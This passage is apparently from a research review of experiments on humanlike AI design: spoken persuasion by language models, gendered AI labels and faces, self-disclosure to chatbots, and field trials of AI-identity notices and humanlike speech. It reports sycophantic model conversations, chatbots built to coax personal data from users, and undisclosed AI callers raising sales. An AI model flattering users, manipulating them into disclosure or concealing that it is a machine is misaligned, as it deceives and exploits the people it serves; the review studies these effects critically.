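Cohn and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2018) in which people invested more money in a system with a standard southern British voice than in systems with regional accents such as Liverpool's or Birmingham's, but only when the system gave them favourable returns. Investment is a measure of behavioural trust, so the result suggests that a prestigious accent helps a system that is already performing well. The experiment compared voices with each other, so it does not show whether any of them would have attracted more money than text.

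### Spoken persuasion by language models

Most studies of persuasion by language models, including *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), have used text. Two 2026 experiments added speech and found that spoken conversations changed people's opinions, but they cannot show how much of the change was due to the voice.

In the larger study, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then spoke aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, in a full-duplex conversation, where either side could interrupt the other. The experimenters told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of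 their views and spoke to no one.

Compared with the control group, people who heard the case that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those who heard the opposite case moved 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which Frantzi and colleagues attribute to a lean in the model. Another possibility is that ten minutes of discussion changes people's minds more than a brief recording does, whatever position the other party takes.

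All the conversations were spoken, so there was no written version to compare them with. The results support the claim by Frantzi and colleagues that the persuasive effects found in text also occur in speech, but they don't show whether the voice made the arguments more persuasive, made no difference or weakened them. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice-based and text-based agents as sparse.

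They also analysed the model's manner, using a second AI model as a judge. It classified between 87% and 98% of conversations in each condition as sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered people or avoided seriously challenging them. People in these conversations felt more in agreement with the model, enjoyed the exchange more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. This resembles the finding that humanlike design improves impressions without raising trust. However, the estimate is imprecise because so few conversations lacked sycophancy. An effect of about half a point on the opinion scale remains possible in either direction, which is larger than the whole effect of arguing that feminism had gone too far.

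In the smaller study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the other side over four turns. The 24 people in the audio group could speak to the model and hear its replies. Their beliefs moved further toward the model's position than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats (p = .002).

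That comparison shows that arguing about a subject changes minds more than chatting about a different one. It can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the control conversations lacked both the voice and the relevant arguments. A group of 32 people who debated in writing also changed their views more than the control group, but Moore and colleagues report no test of audio against text. With groups of 24 and 32, such a test could reliably detect only a difference of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The audio group also saw a transcript as they talked, and the researchers ran some groups at different times without randomly assigning people among them.

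A larger experiment that randomly assigned people to speech or text would fix only some of these problems, because people hold different conversations when they talk than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier, repeated more phrases and covered a wider range of ideas than the typed ones.

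In *Future You* (2025), people talked to an AI version of their future selves through text, a voice or an animated avatar. Career, business and advice made up 52.6% of the text conversations, while people using the voice or avatar talked more often about family and the meaning of life. The three formats had equivalent psychological and emotional outcomes.

If a voice assistant did prove more persuasive than a text one, it might be because people told it more about themselves. A user who mentions her children while talking about her job, for example, gives the model another argument to use. A company deciding whether to add a voice may not need to separate the effect of this disclosure from the effect of the voice itself, since it would get both. The difference does matter for a rule that restricts humanlike voices, because people might reveal just as much to a flat, mechanical voice.

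Researchers could separate the effect of the voice from that of the wording by having the model write each argument once, then presenting it as text, in a mechanical voice or in a natural one. This works for a single message but becomes harder once the user replies, because the next argument has to respond to what that person said. Cohn and colleagues kept the words the same but measured only ratings. Frantzi and colleagues measured changes of opinion but let the words vary.

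### Gender labels in a cooperation game

Gender is easier to isolate than voice, because an experimenter can change a label and leave everything else alone. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, did this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). The table shows the participant's points, which the researchers converted into a cash bonus:

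| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| Participant goes team | 70 | The lowest score |
| Participant goes solo | 100 | 30 |

A player scores more by going solo whatever the partner does, but two players who both go solo get 30 points each instead of the 70 each they would get by both going team. Going team is therefore a risk that works out only if the partner does the same.

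The 402 participants, all from the UK, played one round with each of eight labelled partners. Four were described as human and four as AI, and each set had one partner labelled male, one female, one non-binary and one not identifying with a gender. None of the partners was real, and a computer chose their moves at random, so only the labels could make participants treat them differently.

Participants also predicted each partner's move, which Bazazi and colleagues used to infer why people defected. Someone who goes solo while expecting the partner to go team is taking advantage of that partner, and they call this exploitation. Someone who goes solo while expecting the partner to go solo too may simply be avoiding a loss, which they treat mainly as distrust. These were the results for each label:

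| Partner's label | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Share of defections classed as exploitation (human and AI together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% |

People cooperated most with female-labelled partners and least with male-labelled ones, whether they thought the partner was human or AI. When they defected against an AI of any gender, 41% of the defections were exploitation, compared with 30% against humans. Exploitation was most common against the female-labelled AI.

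Bazazi and colleagues emphasise this last result and warn that giving an AI a gender invites the exploitation that women already face. A person who exploits the female-labelled AI expects it to be obliging and profits at its expense. With an everyday assistant, the equivalent would be a user who makes heavy demands and offers little in return. This is close to the opposite of a persona gaining influence over its user, so the finding does not support the worry that a character like Maya will lead customers astray.

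The results may not show a greater willingness to exploit women either, because participants who expected cooperation took advantage of female- and male-labelled partners equally often. The published percentages imply that in 100 games against female-labelled partners, human and AI combined, participants expected cooperation in about 73 and went solo anyway in about 20 of those, or 28%. In 100 games against male-labelled partners, they expected cooperation in only about 40 and went solo in about 11 of those, also 28%.

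This happens because the classification depends on what participants expect as well as what they want. A purely selfish player goes solo every time. Bazazi and colleagues would count that player as exploiting a partner who seems kind and distrusting one who seems selfish, although the player's motive is the same in both games. They acknowledge that a player who goes solo expecting the partner to do the same may be selfish or pessimistic. The clearest effect of the gender labels is therefore that people expect women to cooperate more than men. The same calculation can't be done for AI partners alone from the published figures, so participants may still be somewhat more willing to exploit a female-labelled AI.

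According to the abstract, people also distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans. This conflicts with the results section, where participants defected out of distrust most often against male humans.

### Cooperation as a form of trust

The cooperation rates are better evidence about trust than the exploitation rates. A participant who cooperates risks getting the lowest score if the partner defects, so the choice partly measures behavioural trust. Participants cooperated with the AI labelled female about 15 percentage points more often than with the one labelled male. Friendly design made no such difference in the trust game that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran.

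Much of the gap seems to come from people's reluctance to cooperate with an AI labelled male. Participants cooperated 6.5 points more with the AI labelled female, and 8.2 points less with the AI labelled male, than with the AI that did not identify with a gender. The margin of error is roughly seven points either way, so the evidence for the decrease is slightly stronger than the evidence for the increase. Bazazi and colleagues likewise found that participants treated male partners differently from the other three groups, which they treated much alike.

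The "no gender" label is an imperfect baseline because it also draws attention to gender. Participants read that each bot, after training by playing the game, had to state which gender it identified with. Ordinary assistants come with no such statement, and users assign them a gender themselves. According to research that Bazazi and colleagues cite, people tend to perceive ChatGPT as male, but as female when descriptions emphasise abilities such as emotional support. A developer who removes an assistant's female name may therefore leave some users thinking of it as male.

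The design probably made the labels more influential than they would be in practice. Each participant met eight partners in quick succession. The partners differed only in their labels, and participants knew nothing else about them. Many participants must have realised that the study was about gender. People who use an assistant normally meet one persona and can judge it by its answers. The game also involved no conversation, and the AI never asked for anything or gave advice, so participants had no opportunity to comply.

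### Gendered AI managers

In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) describe two experiments in which each participant encountered only one AI. Participants worked with others online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. An AI manager then supposedly judged their performance and awarded one player a £0.50 bonus, but the choice was random. Participants rated the manager before and after the decision on six qualities, including trust, competence and fairness.

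In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description that called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager" and presented it as capable or hesitant. Gender had no significant effect on any of the six ratings, and it did not change how people reacted to good or bad news. Winning the bonus mattered most. Describing the manager as capable reduced disappointment among people who did not win.

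The second experiment, with 1,348 people, replaced the description with a face. To make the faces, the researchers showed a separate group pairs of slightly distorted portraits, asked which looked more like, for example, a competent woman, and averaged the chosen portraits. This time, participants rated managers with feminine faces as more trustworthy and more competent than those with masculine faces. This advantage was small and largely disappeared among people who did not win the bonus. Perceived gender accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each rating, compared with 6% to 7% for winning the bonus. Ratings of fairness, leadership and willingness to work with the manager did not differ overall.

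Han and colleagues conclude that faces trigger gender stereotypes that text does not, but the evidence for this is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. They assigned the faces at random but analysed the results by how feminine or masculine each participant judged the face to be, because people often disagreed with the intended gender. Participants made those judgements at the end, after learning whether they had won. Someone who had come to like the manager might therefore have seen its face as more feminine, which would produce the same pattern with cause and effect reversed. Han and colleagues also ran the text and face versions as separate experiments, and the versions differed in how they conveyed competence as well as gender.

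They also wrongly predicted the direction of the effect. They expected bias against female managers, partly because an earlier study by Cui and Yasseri had found that people judged female AI managers more harshly after unfavourable decisions.

The null result in text has some outside support. Han and colleagues cite Bastiansen and colleagues (2022) for the finding that gender stereotypes often fail to activate when people chat with a text-only bot. However, elsewhere in the paper they cite the same study for the claim that people often see female-coded systems as warmer but less competent. Both could be true if stereotypes appear only in some conditions, but Han and colleagues don't specify the conditions in their second-hand account.

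Text can't fully explain this, because gender made a large difference in the cooperation game, where partners had only an icon and a written label. What people knew about the AI may matter more. Players in the game knew only the label, whereas the manager came with a description of its abilities and then either gave people money or didn't. If people use gender mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge, its influence should fade as they learn how well an assistant performs. No one has tested this by varying the track record of the same labelled AI.

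### Does any gender cue raise compliance?

None of these gender experiments measured compliance. The nearest evidence is a 2009 experiment by Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, which Bazazi and colleagues cite as showing that a robot's gender can affect people's willingness to donate money. The result may not carry over to voice or text assistants, because a robot is in the same room as the person it asks.

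On present evidence, no gender cue reliably increases compliance with an assistant's recommendations, and the effects on trust and competence have no consistent direction. A female label raised cooperation relative to a male one, a pronoun made no difference to ratings of a manager, and a feminine face helped slightly when the news was good. For voices, Jones and Zellou failed to reproduce the gender stereotypes that Nass, Moon and Green had reported.

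This pattern could mean that gender has little effect. It could also mean that the effects depend on the task, as stereotype transfer implies, and cancel out when researchers average across tasks. Research that Han and colleagues review supports the second explanation, since people often prefer male-coded agents for technical or evaluative work and judge female-coded ones more favourably in caring roles. If the effects do depend on the task, the name "Maya" might help a pharmacy assistant and harm a tax adviser. An experiment could test this by having a male and a female voice give identical advice on both subjects and recording whether participants follow it.

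## Experiments on what people reveal to humanlike systems

People might confide in a humanlike assistant because it seems to care, or in a machinelike one because it can't judge them. The pharmacy customer, for example, told the truth about her drinking only to the text box. Experiments support both predictions, which conflict less than they seem to because whether a system seems to care depends on how it behaves, while fear of judgement depends on who the user thinks is listening.

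The prediction about caring systems draws on research into friendship. According to Altman and Taylor's Social Penetration Theory (1973), two people grow closer as they tell each other more about themselves, including more intimate things. Psychologists call people "openers" if their attentiveness leads others to confide in them, and *Tailored to you* (2026) suggests that an agreeable, validating AI can have the same effect.

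The fear-of-judgement prediction draws on research into questionnaires. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, who found that people disclosed more in computerised assessments than in traditional ones, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Weisband and Kiesler thought computers gave people "an illusion of privacy".

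### An interviewer that people believed was a machine

Gratch and colleagues tested the fear of judgement with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen. She asked spoken questions about topics such as sleep, nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the character was fully automated. They told the rest that a colleague in another room was watching, listening and controlling it like a puppet. In both groups, software ran the character in some sessions and a hidden operator ran it in others.

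People who believed they had talked to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person controlled the character (an average total of 16.5 points against 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to slant answers to look good (56.3 against 59.8, p = .05). Who actually controlled the character made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.75 for fear, but their test statistic implies about 0.39.

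The exclusions weaken the result further. The researchers recruited 239 people and kept 154, then dropped nine more sessions in which the software failed. Of the 85 people excluded first, 21 were removed because the operator had found out what the participant had been told. The other 64 or so must have given the wrong answer when asked whether a human or a computer had controlled the character. If people who dislike being watched are quicker to believe that someone is watching, the remaining "human" group would have been more fearful from the start.

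Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. In a journal article on the experiment, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) add that observers rated the computer group as more willing to disclose. The university's news site, USC Today, reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms", but neither measure can show this, because no one checked the answers against the facts.

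Both groups met the same sympathetic face and voice, so the experiment isn't evidence for machinelike design. It compared an unobserved conversation with one in which a stranger watched and controlled the character. The observed conversation also differs from an ordinary interview with a nurse. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I don't even know these people." If the result holds, telling users that they are talking to an AI could make them more candid. But if the company's staff could read the conversations later, users would be wrong to assume that they were unobserved.

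### Machines, people and faces

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies that compared disclosure to artificial agents and to human partners who performed equally well, and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). If fear of judgement were the main influence on disclosure, people should generally tell machines more than they tell other people.

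That average could hide opposite effects on different topics. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, Chen, Li and Ham (2024) review a study by Pickard and colleagues (2016) in which people preferred to discuss sensitive and negative matters with a virtual interviewer, and positive ones with a human. The effect may also depend on the person. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch found that socially anxious people revealed more information, and more intimate information, to a virtual human than to a real person on video. If fear of judgement explains the effect, it should be strongest in socially anxious people.

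A face could reduce this advantage by making people feel that someone is there. In an experiment by Pickard and Roster (2020), which Chen and colleagues also review, people disclosed more to a faceless system than to a human or a virtual human, and about the same amount to those two. In an online experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, people gave broader and deeper information to a chatbot with a small, stylised photo of a woman than to one with a robot picture or a plain circle. A small picture beside a text box may make people feel less watched than an animated face that asks questions aloud, but neither experiment tested this.

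In another study from the same review, Sah and Peng (2015) found both effects on a health website. Humanlike pictures made people more self-conscious and less forthcoming, while humanlike wording made them more forthcoming. We would expect this if people feel watched when they see a face and take friendly wording as a sign of goodwill.

### What people say they would tell a chatbot

Chen and colleagues varied appearance and wording together, but no one in their experiment talked to a chatbot. The 248 participants, from a Chinese survey platform, watched a video in which someone with insomnia asked a chatbot for help, and imagined being that person. They then rated how willing they would be to tell the chatbot things such as their taste in music, their health information and the length of their longest relationship. These were the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

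| Chatbot's appearance | Humanlike style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon human | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

The humanlike style raised stated willingness by almost one point, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Appearance made no difference on average, but the style's effect was about twice as large when the chatbot looked human (p = .03 for the interaction). Chen and colleagues interpret this as an expectancy violation, in which a human face leads people to expect human conversation, so "Please enter a question" disappoints them more than it would coming from a robot.

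The data give this explanation only modest support. With the mechanical style, the human face lowered willingness by 0.42 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .065). Expectancy violations theory also allows for pleasant surprises, so the robot that chatted like a person could have scored highest, but it didn't. People may simply dislike mismatches. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't ask participants what they had expected.

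The scripts differed in more than friendliness. The humanlike chatbot asked about the problem and promised targeted advice, which gives people a practical reason to tell it more. The mechanical one credited its advice to an online encyclopedia and ended with "Conversation closed". Participants also rated the humanlike style as more secure, although they had learned nothing about how either version handled data.

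A stated willingness to disclose is weaker evidence than disclosure itself, because people can say they would share their health information without revealing any of it. People also often hand over data despite the worries they express, a gap that researchers call the privacy paradox. Ratings of willingness can therefore overstate or understate how much people disclose, and they don't show whether the information would be true.

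### Chatbots designed to collect personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured what people actually gave away. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots built on one of three openly available models. Participants chose their own topics and learned the full purpose of the experiment only afterwards. There were four kinds of chatbot:

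- **Ordinary.** It chatted and answered questions, with no instruction to collect data.
- **Blunt.** It openly asked for personal information.
- **Helpful.** It dealt with the user's request before asking.
- **Reciprocal.** It also helped before asking, but added empathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

Software counted the personal details in each conversation, from age and hobbies to health and income. The blunt and helpful versions collected the most, and did not differ significantly from each other. The reciprocal version collected significantly fewer than either, though more than the ordinary version. Zhan and colleagues' abstract calls the social strategy the most effective, which is wrong if "effective" means collecting the most data.

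The reciprocal version's advantage was in how people felt about it. They saw less privacy risk in it than in the blunt version, and trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the blunt version, and one said it felt like an interrogation. No one reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, although a few people found its stories inauthentic.

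People also lied less to the reciprocal version than to the blunt or helpful ones. Zhan and colleagues checked a random sample of 70 participants who admitted giving false details, comparing their answers with their recruitment-site profiles where possible. They confirmed false details in 40 cases: 16 with the blunt version, 17 with the helpful one, four with the reciprocal one and three with the ordinary one. The three data-collecting versions asked for information about equally often, so the reciprocal version's low figure isn't just the result of asking fewer questions.

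It remains unclear which version obtained more true information. Suppose the blunt chatbot collected 12 details, a quarter of them false, and the reciprocal one collected eight, all true. The blunt one would still have collected more true details, nine to eight, but its operator couldn't tell which nine were true. Zhan and colleagues could check only basic facts such as age and country, so they couldn't compare how many true details each version collected. They also counted a hobby and an illness equally.

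The fairest test of the social cues compares the reciprocal version with the helpful one, since both answered the user before asking questions. The cues reduced both the amount of data users revealed and their sense of risk. But the reciprocal version's assurance of confidentiality was also a claim about what would happen to the data, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to worry less. Participants also found that its questions followed more naturally from the conversation. Either difference, rather than empathy, could have lowered the perceived risk.

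The conversational format may affect disclosure more than the chatbot's persona does. Zhan and colleagues gave another group a form that asked for personal data in exchange for a more personalised chat, and only 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of people who used the data-collecting chatbots. However, the form was clearly optional, and people may find it awkward to ignore a question in the middle of a conversation. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, obtained more data than the two smaller ones without seeming riskier. Current systems far surpass it, so these results may understate what a chatbot could now collect.

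### When the chatbot confides first

A persona with a life story can confide in the user. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments, going back to Moon (2000), in which people revealed more after a computer had "revealed" something about itself. The benefits depended on whether the computer's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) asked students in Germany to swap written answers to personal questions with a partner they believed was live. Either real students or PaLM 2, an older Google model playing invented students, had produced the partner's answers in advance. When everyone thought the partner was human, participants who read the AI's answers used slightly more words about themselves,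 their emotions and their relationships than those who read real students' answers (a score of 34.8 against 33.3, p = .049). The AI's answers also scored higher on this measure than the real students' answers (38.0 against 32.3).

This fits the idea that people respond to personal disclosures with their own, but a word count is a crude measure of disclosure, since "My friends make me happy" scores highly and reveals little. The AI's answers may also have differed from the students' in other ways that encouraged people to open up.

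People gave shorter replies and felt less close to their partner when Kleinert and colleagues told them it was an AI. If shorter replies mean less disclosure, this is the opposite of what fear of judgement would predict. The setting may explain the difference. Someone getting to know a fellow student wants to be known in return, and has little reason to make that effort with a machine. A patient with an embarrassing symptom has something to hide, so a listener that can't judge is more useful.

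*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led interviews, found that 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because no one seemed to be observing or evaluating them, while some gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to engage.

### What regular users report

Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death. A few used only text, because they thought they would get absorbed in a voice conversation and reveal too much. But one person felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without solving the problem.

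Participants in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of personalised health support, gave the other explanation. They said they told the system about bereavement, anxiety and overwork because it wasn't a person and wouldn't judge them. Both studies rely on people's own accounts of why they opened up, which may be wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since a chatbot can sound sympathetic even to a user who is confident that no person is there to judge them.

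Records of real conversations show how much people reveal, but not why. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal information in more than 35% of users' turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. The chatbot's friendly manner might have drawn the information out, but the figures would look the same if these users already wanted to discuss something personal, such as a divorce, and would have done so whatever its manner.

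## Field experiments with real customers and workers

Field experiments, like records of real conversations, show how people behave in ordinary life, but they can also show what caused that behaviour. A company randomly gives its customers or workers different versions of an assistant, and researchers compare what each group does. People who don't know about the experiment have no reason to please the experimenter, and they have something at stake. For example, a truck driver who hangs up on a dispatcher's call may miss out on paid work. Field samples also include distracted and uninterested people, whom Adam and colleagues removed from their test of "Alex" using attention checks.

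In these experiments, the company decides which versions to test and what to record. It usually records answered calls, sales or repayments, and seldom whether the customer ended up better off. Researchers also can't easily ask people what they thought they were talking to. This is a serious gap because some of the experiments compared a chatbot that people could mistake for a human with one that identified itself as a machine.

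### What an AI-identity notice costs

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, produced the best-known estimate, and one of the oldest, of what a company loses by telling people that they are talking to an AI. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers, and the calls followed a tightly structured script. The calls offered a loan renewal on attractive terms, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, and customers answered within about a minute.

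Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the outset, purchases fell by 79.7%. This is a relative figure, so if 20 in every 100 customers would buy without the notice, about four would buy with it. A chatbot that identified itself therefore sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

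Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when the notice came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of CASA, under which a notice should change almost nothing. The 79.7% also reflects the company's gain from concealment as much as its loss from disclosure, since the comparison group had no reason to think the caller was a machine.

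The loss was much smaller in a later experiment. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Its chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers, named a route and asked whether they could take a load. It began some of the calls by introducing itself as an AI customer-service agent.

About 85% of drivers responded to the plain chatbot without the notice, and about 74% responded with it. The abstract of *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* gives the loss as "around 11%", but the full results show that this means 11 percentage points, a relative fall of 13%. The chatbot gave the notice in its opening sentence, after the driver had picked up, so the extra non-responders presumably heard it and then hung up or said nothing.

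However, the platform wanted drivers who would take loads, and the notice did not detectably reduce the number who showed an intention to accept one. For every 1,000 drivers called, about 111 fewer responded with the notice, but 362 showed an intention to accept the load, compared with 354 without it. The margin of error for this difference is about 32 drivers either way, so the notice could still have lost the platform up to 24 interested drivers. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who dropped out would have turned the load down anyway.

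The notice was also rather weak. In Chinese, the chatbot called itself the platform's "intelligent customer service", then told the driver in its next turn, "I am the dispatcher". A driver on a noisy road could easily have missed the first phrase and believed the second. A clearer notice might have harmed the platform more.

Job applicants seem to mind talking to an AI even less. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company in the Philippines randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna always said at the start that it was an AI, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. Among those given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

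Those figures don't isolate the effect of the notice, because every applicant who spoke to Anna heard it. Applicants also had a reason to stay on the line that someone receiving a sales call does not. As for the 78%, Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that the AI's availability at any time was probably one of the main attractions. Still, the experiment shows that a system can identify itself and do its job well. Of the applicants assigned to Anna, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, and transcript analysis found that Anna elicited more information relevant to hiring.

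The effect of a notice ranges from the loss of most of a company's sales to no measurable loss of interested drivers. Some of this difference may reflect people becoming more used to AI over time, since Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI softened the reaction. The purpose of the call probably matters too. A stranger selling a loan needs the customer's trust immediately, whereas a driver already registered with a freight platform can judge an offer by its route and price.

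### Filler words on the phone

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot does better if it talks more like a person. They tried two kinds of cue. Interjections were words such as "well", "eh" and "super", and filler words were hesitations such as "that, uh" and "so, um". Some drivers heard one kind, some heard both, and some heard both after the AI-identity notice. The results of Xu and colleagues work out like this for every 1,000 drivers called:

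| Chatbot's speech | Responded | Showed an intention to accept the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 850 | 354 |
| Plain, with notice | 739 | 362 |
| Interjections | 906 | 455 |
| Filler words | 923 | 551 |
| Both | 923 | 487 |
| Both, with notice | 868 | 504 |

The abstract reports gains of over 5.6% in responses and 10.1% in intended acceptance. These are also percentage points, and they match the results for interjections alone, the least effective of the humanlike versions. With interjections, the number of interested drivers rose from 354 to 455, a gain of 10.1 points, or 29% in relative terms. Filler words alone raised the number by more than half.

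The third headline figure, a 24.9% increase in conversation length, must be a relative increase because length isn't itself a percentage. It is less impressive than the other two. A chatbot that says "that, uh" before each place name takes longer to finish its sentences, so conversations would run somewhat longer whatever the driver did. In the full results, filler words made a significant difference to the main measure of length, but interjections alone did not.

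These are large effects for such small cues, and each group contained nearly 1,800 drivers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the trust game, by contrast, friendly design made no difference to how much money people risked, but drivers risked very little by expressing interest. When a driver asked about pay, the chatbot replied that someone would discuss the price later, so a "yes" committed the driver only to another phone call. Xu and colleagues also graded each driver's interest as high, medium or low, and found the largest gains in the medium group. Only filler words used alone significantly increased the number of highly interested drivers.

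Adding interjections to filler words reduced the share of interested drivers by about six percentage points compared with filler words alone. This conflicts with the laboratory finding by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues that humanlike cues have additive effects on impressions. Perhaps "um" sounds unplanned and "Super!" sounds like a salesman, but the experiment can't establish whether this explains the result.

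It's also unclear whether drivers responded to humanlike speech itself or mistook the chatbot for a person. Hesitations make that mistake easier, and drivers have ordinary reasons to be polite to a human caller. The versions with a notice help to separate these explanations. When the chatbot used both kinds of cue, the notice reduced responses by 5.5 points, half its effect on the plain chatbot, and the share of interested drivers did not fall. The version with both kinds of cue and a notice had about 150 more interested drivers per 1,000 than the plain chatbot without a notice, but its small lead in responses was not statistically significant.

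If all the drivers understood the notice, that gain can't be explained by drivers mistaking the chatbot for a person. But the notice was brief, the chatbot immediately contradicted it, and a hesitant, natural-sounding voice would have made the contradiction more convincing. Requiring drivers to acknowledge the notice would settle the question.

Xu and colleagues think the cues work by increasing trust. Their evidence is that about half of drivers disclosed information to the plain chatbot, and filler words raised this share by almost 11 points. In the sample calls, the information was practical: where the truck was, whether it was empty and when it would arrive. Drivers looking for work benefit from sharing this, and anyone who stays on the line longer has more chances to do so. The extra disclosure is therefore weak evidence of trust, and weak evidence that filler words would get people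 to reveal something they would rather keep private.

YunYou adopted the humanlike speech after the experiment. Among 572 drivers whom the chatbot called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by about seven percentage points and intended acceptance by about 12. There was no comparison group, so a busier season or better loads could explain the increases, but the gains did not disappear immediately after the experiment ended.

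### No best voice

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (2025, revised May 2026), Jia, Hu and colleagues compared humanlike chatbot voices in five randomised experiments with 123,946 outbound calls. They varied the voice's apparent age and gender, its emotional tone, and whether the chatbot made its pitch as a statement, a question or a rhetorical question.

No single voice worked best in every case. The perceived age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one. Plain statements worked better than either kind of question, but this result is about wording and would presumably hold for written messages too.

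The null result on age deserves some confidence because the experiments were large. If each experiment split about 25,000 calls between two voices, and 10% of customers said yes, a difference of one percentage point would have been easy to detect. But Jia and colleagues report that results varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or status of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend.

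With so many combinations of voice and context to compare, some of the differences in their effects may be due to chance. A company would therefore have to test voices on its own customers. One that makes 100,000 calls can do that cheaply, and could then use the voice that works best on each type of customer. A comparison of average sales between voices would not reveal the influence gained this way.

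The experiments had no neutral baseline voice, because every telephone voice has some tone and suggests some age. They therefore show which voices led to more sales, but not whether a voice leads to more sales than text.

Gender had a clearer effect in debt collection. *Does Bot Gender Matter?* (2025) reports that female AI callers raised the odds of a positive repayment intention by 28.3%. If half of borrowers would otherwise have expressed that intention, the share would rise to 56%. The effect was larger in tenser calls, such as those with customers who were uncooperative at the start. The proposed explanation is that female voices reduced the tension.

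If the effects of gender stereotypes depend on the task, this result doesn't contradict the one from sales calls. But the debt study measured borrowers' intention to pay, and borrowers often fail to pay after saying they will.

Companies sometimes choose a persona before they have such evidence. Jabarian said in the podcast that Anna had a female voice partly because people find female voices easier to talk to. The interview experiment did not include a male voice for comparison.

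### Selling old clothes to Teddy

*Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020) is the nearest thing to a field test of a chatbot's name. The researchers built a Facebook Messenger chatbot for an American clothing retailer that buys used maternity wear. Customers described the clothes they wanted to sell, received a cash offer and, if they accepted, gave their name and address to get a shipping label. The researchers counted a transaction as complete when the customer got the label.

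The chatbot had up to three humanlike features, each switched on at random. One was a joke before the offer. Another was a delay, as if someone were typing at 70 words a minute. The third, which the researchers called social presence, combined a human name such as Teddy, casual language and the signs that Messenger shows when a person is reading or typing.

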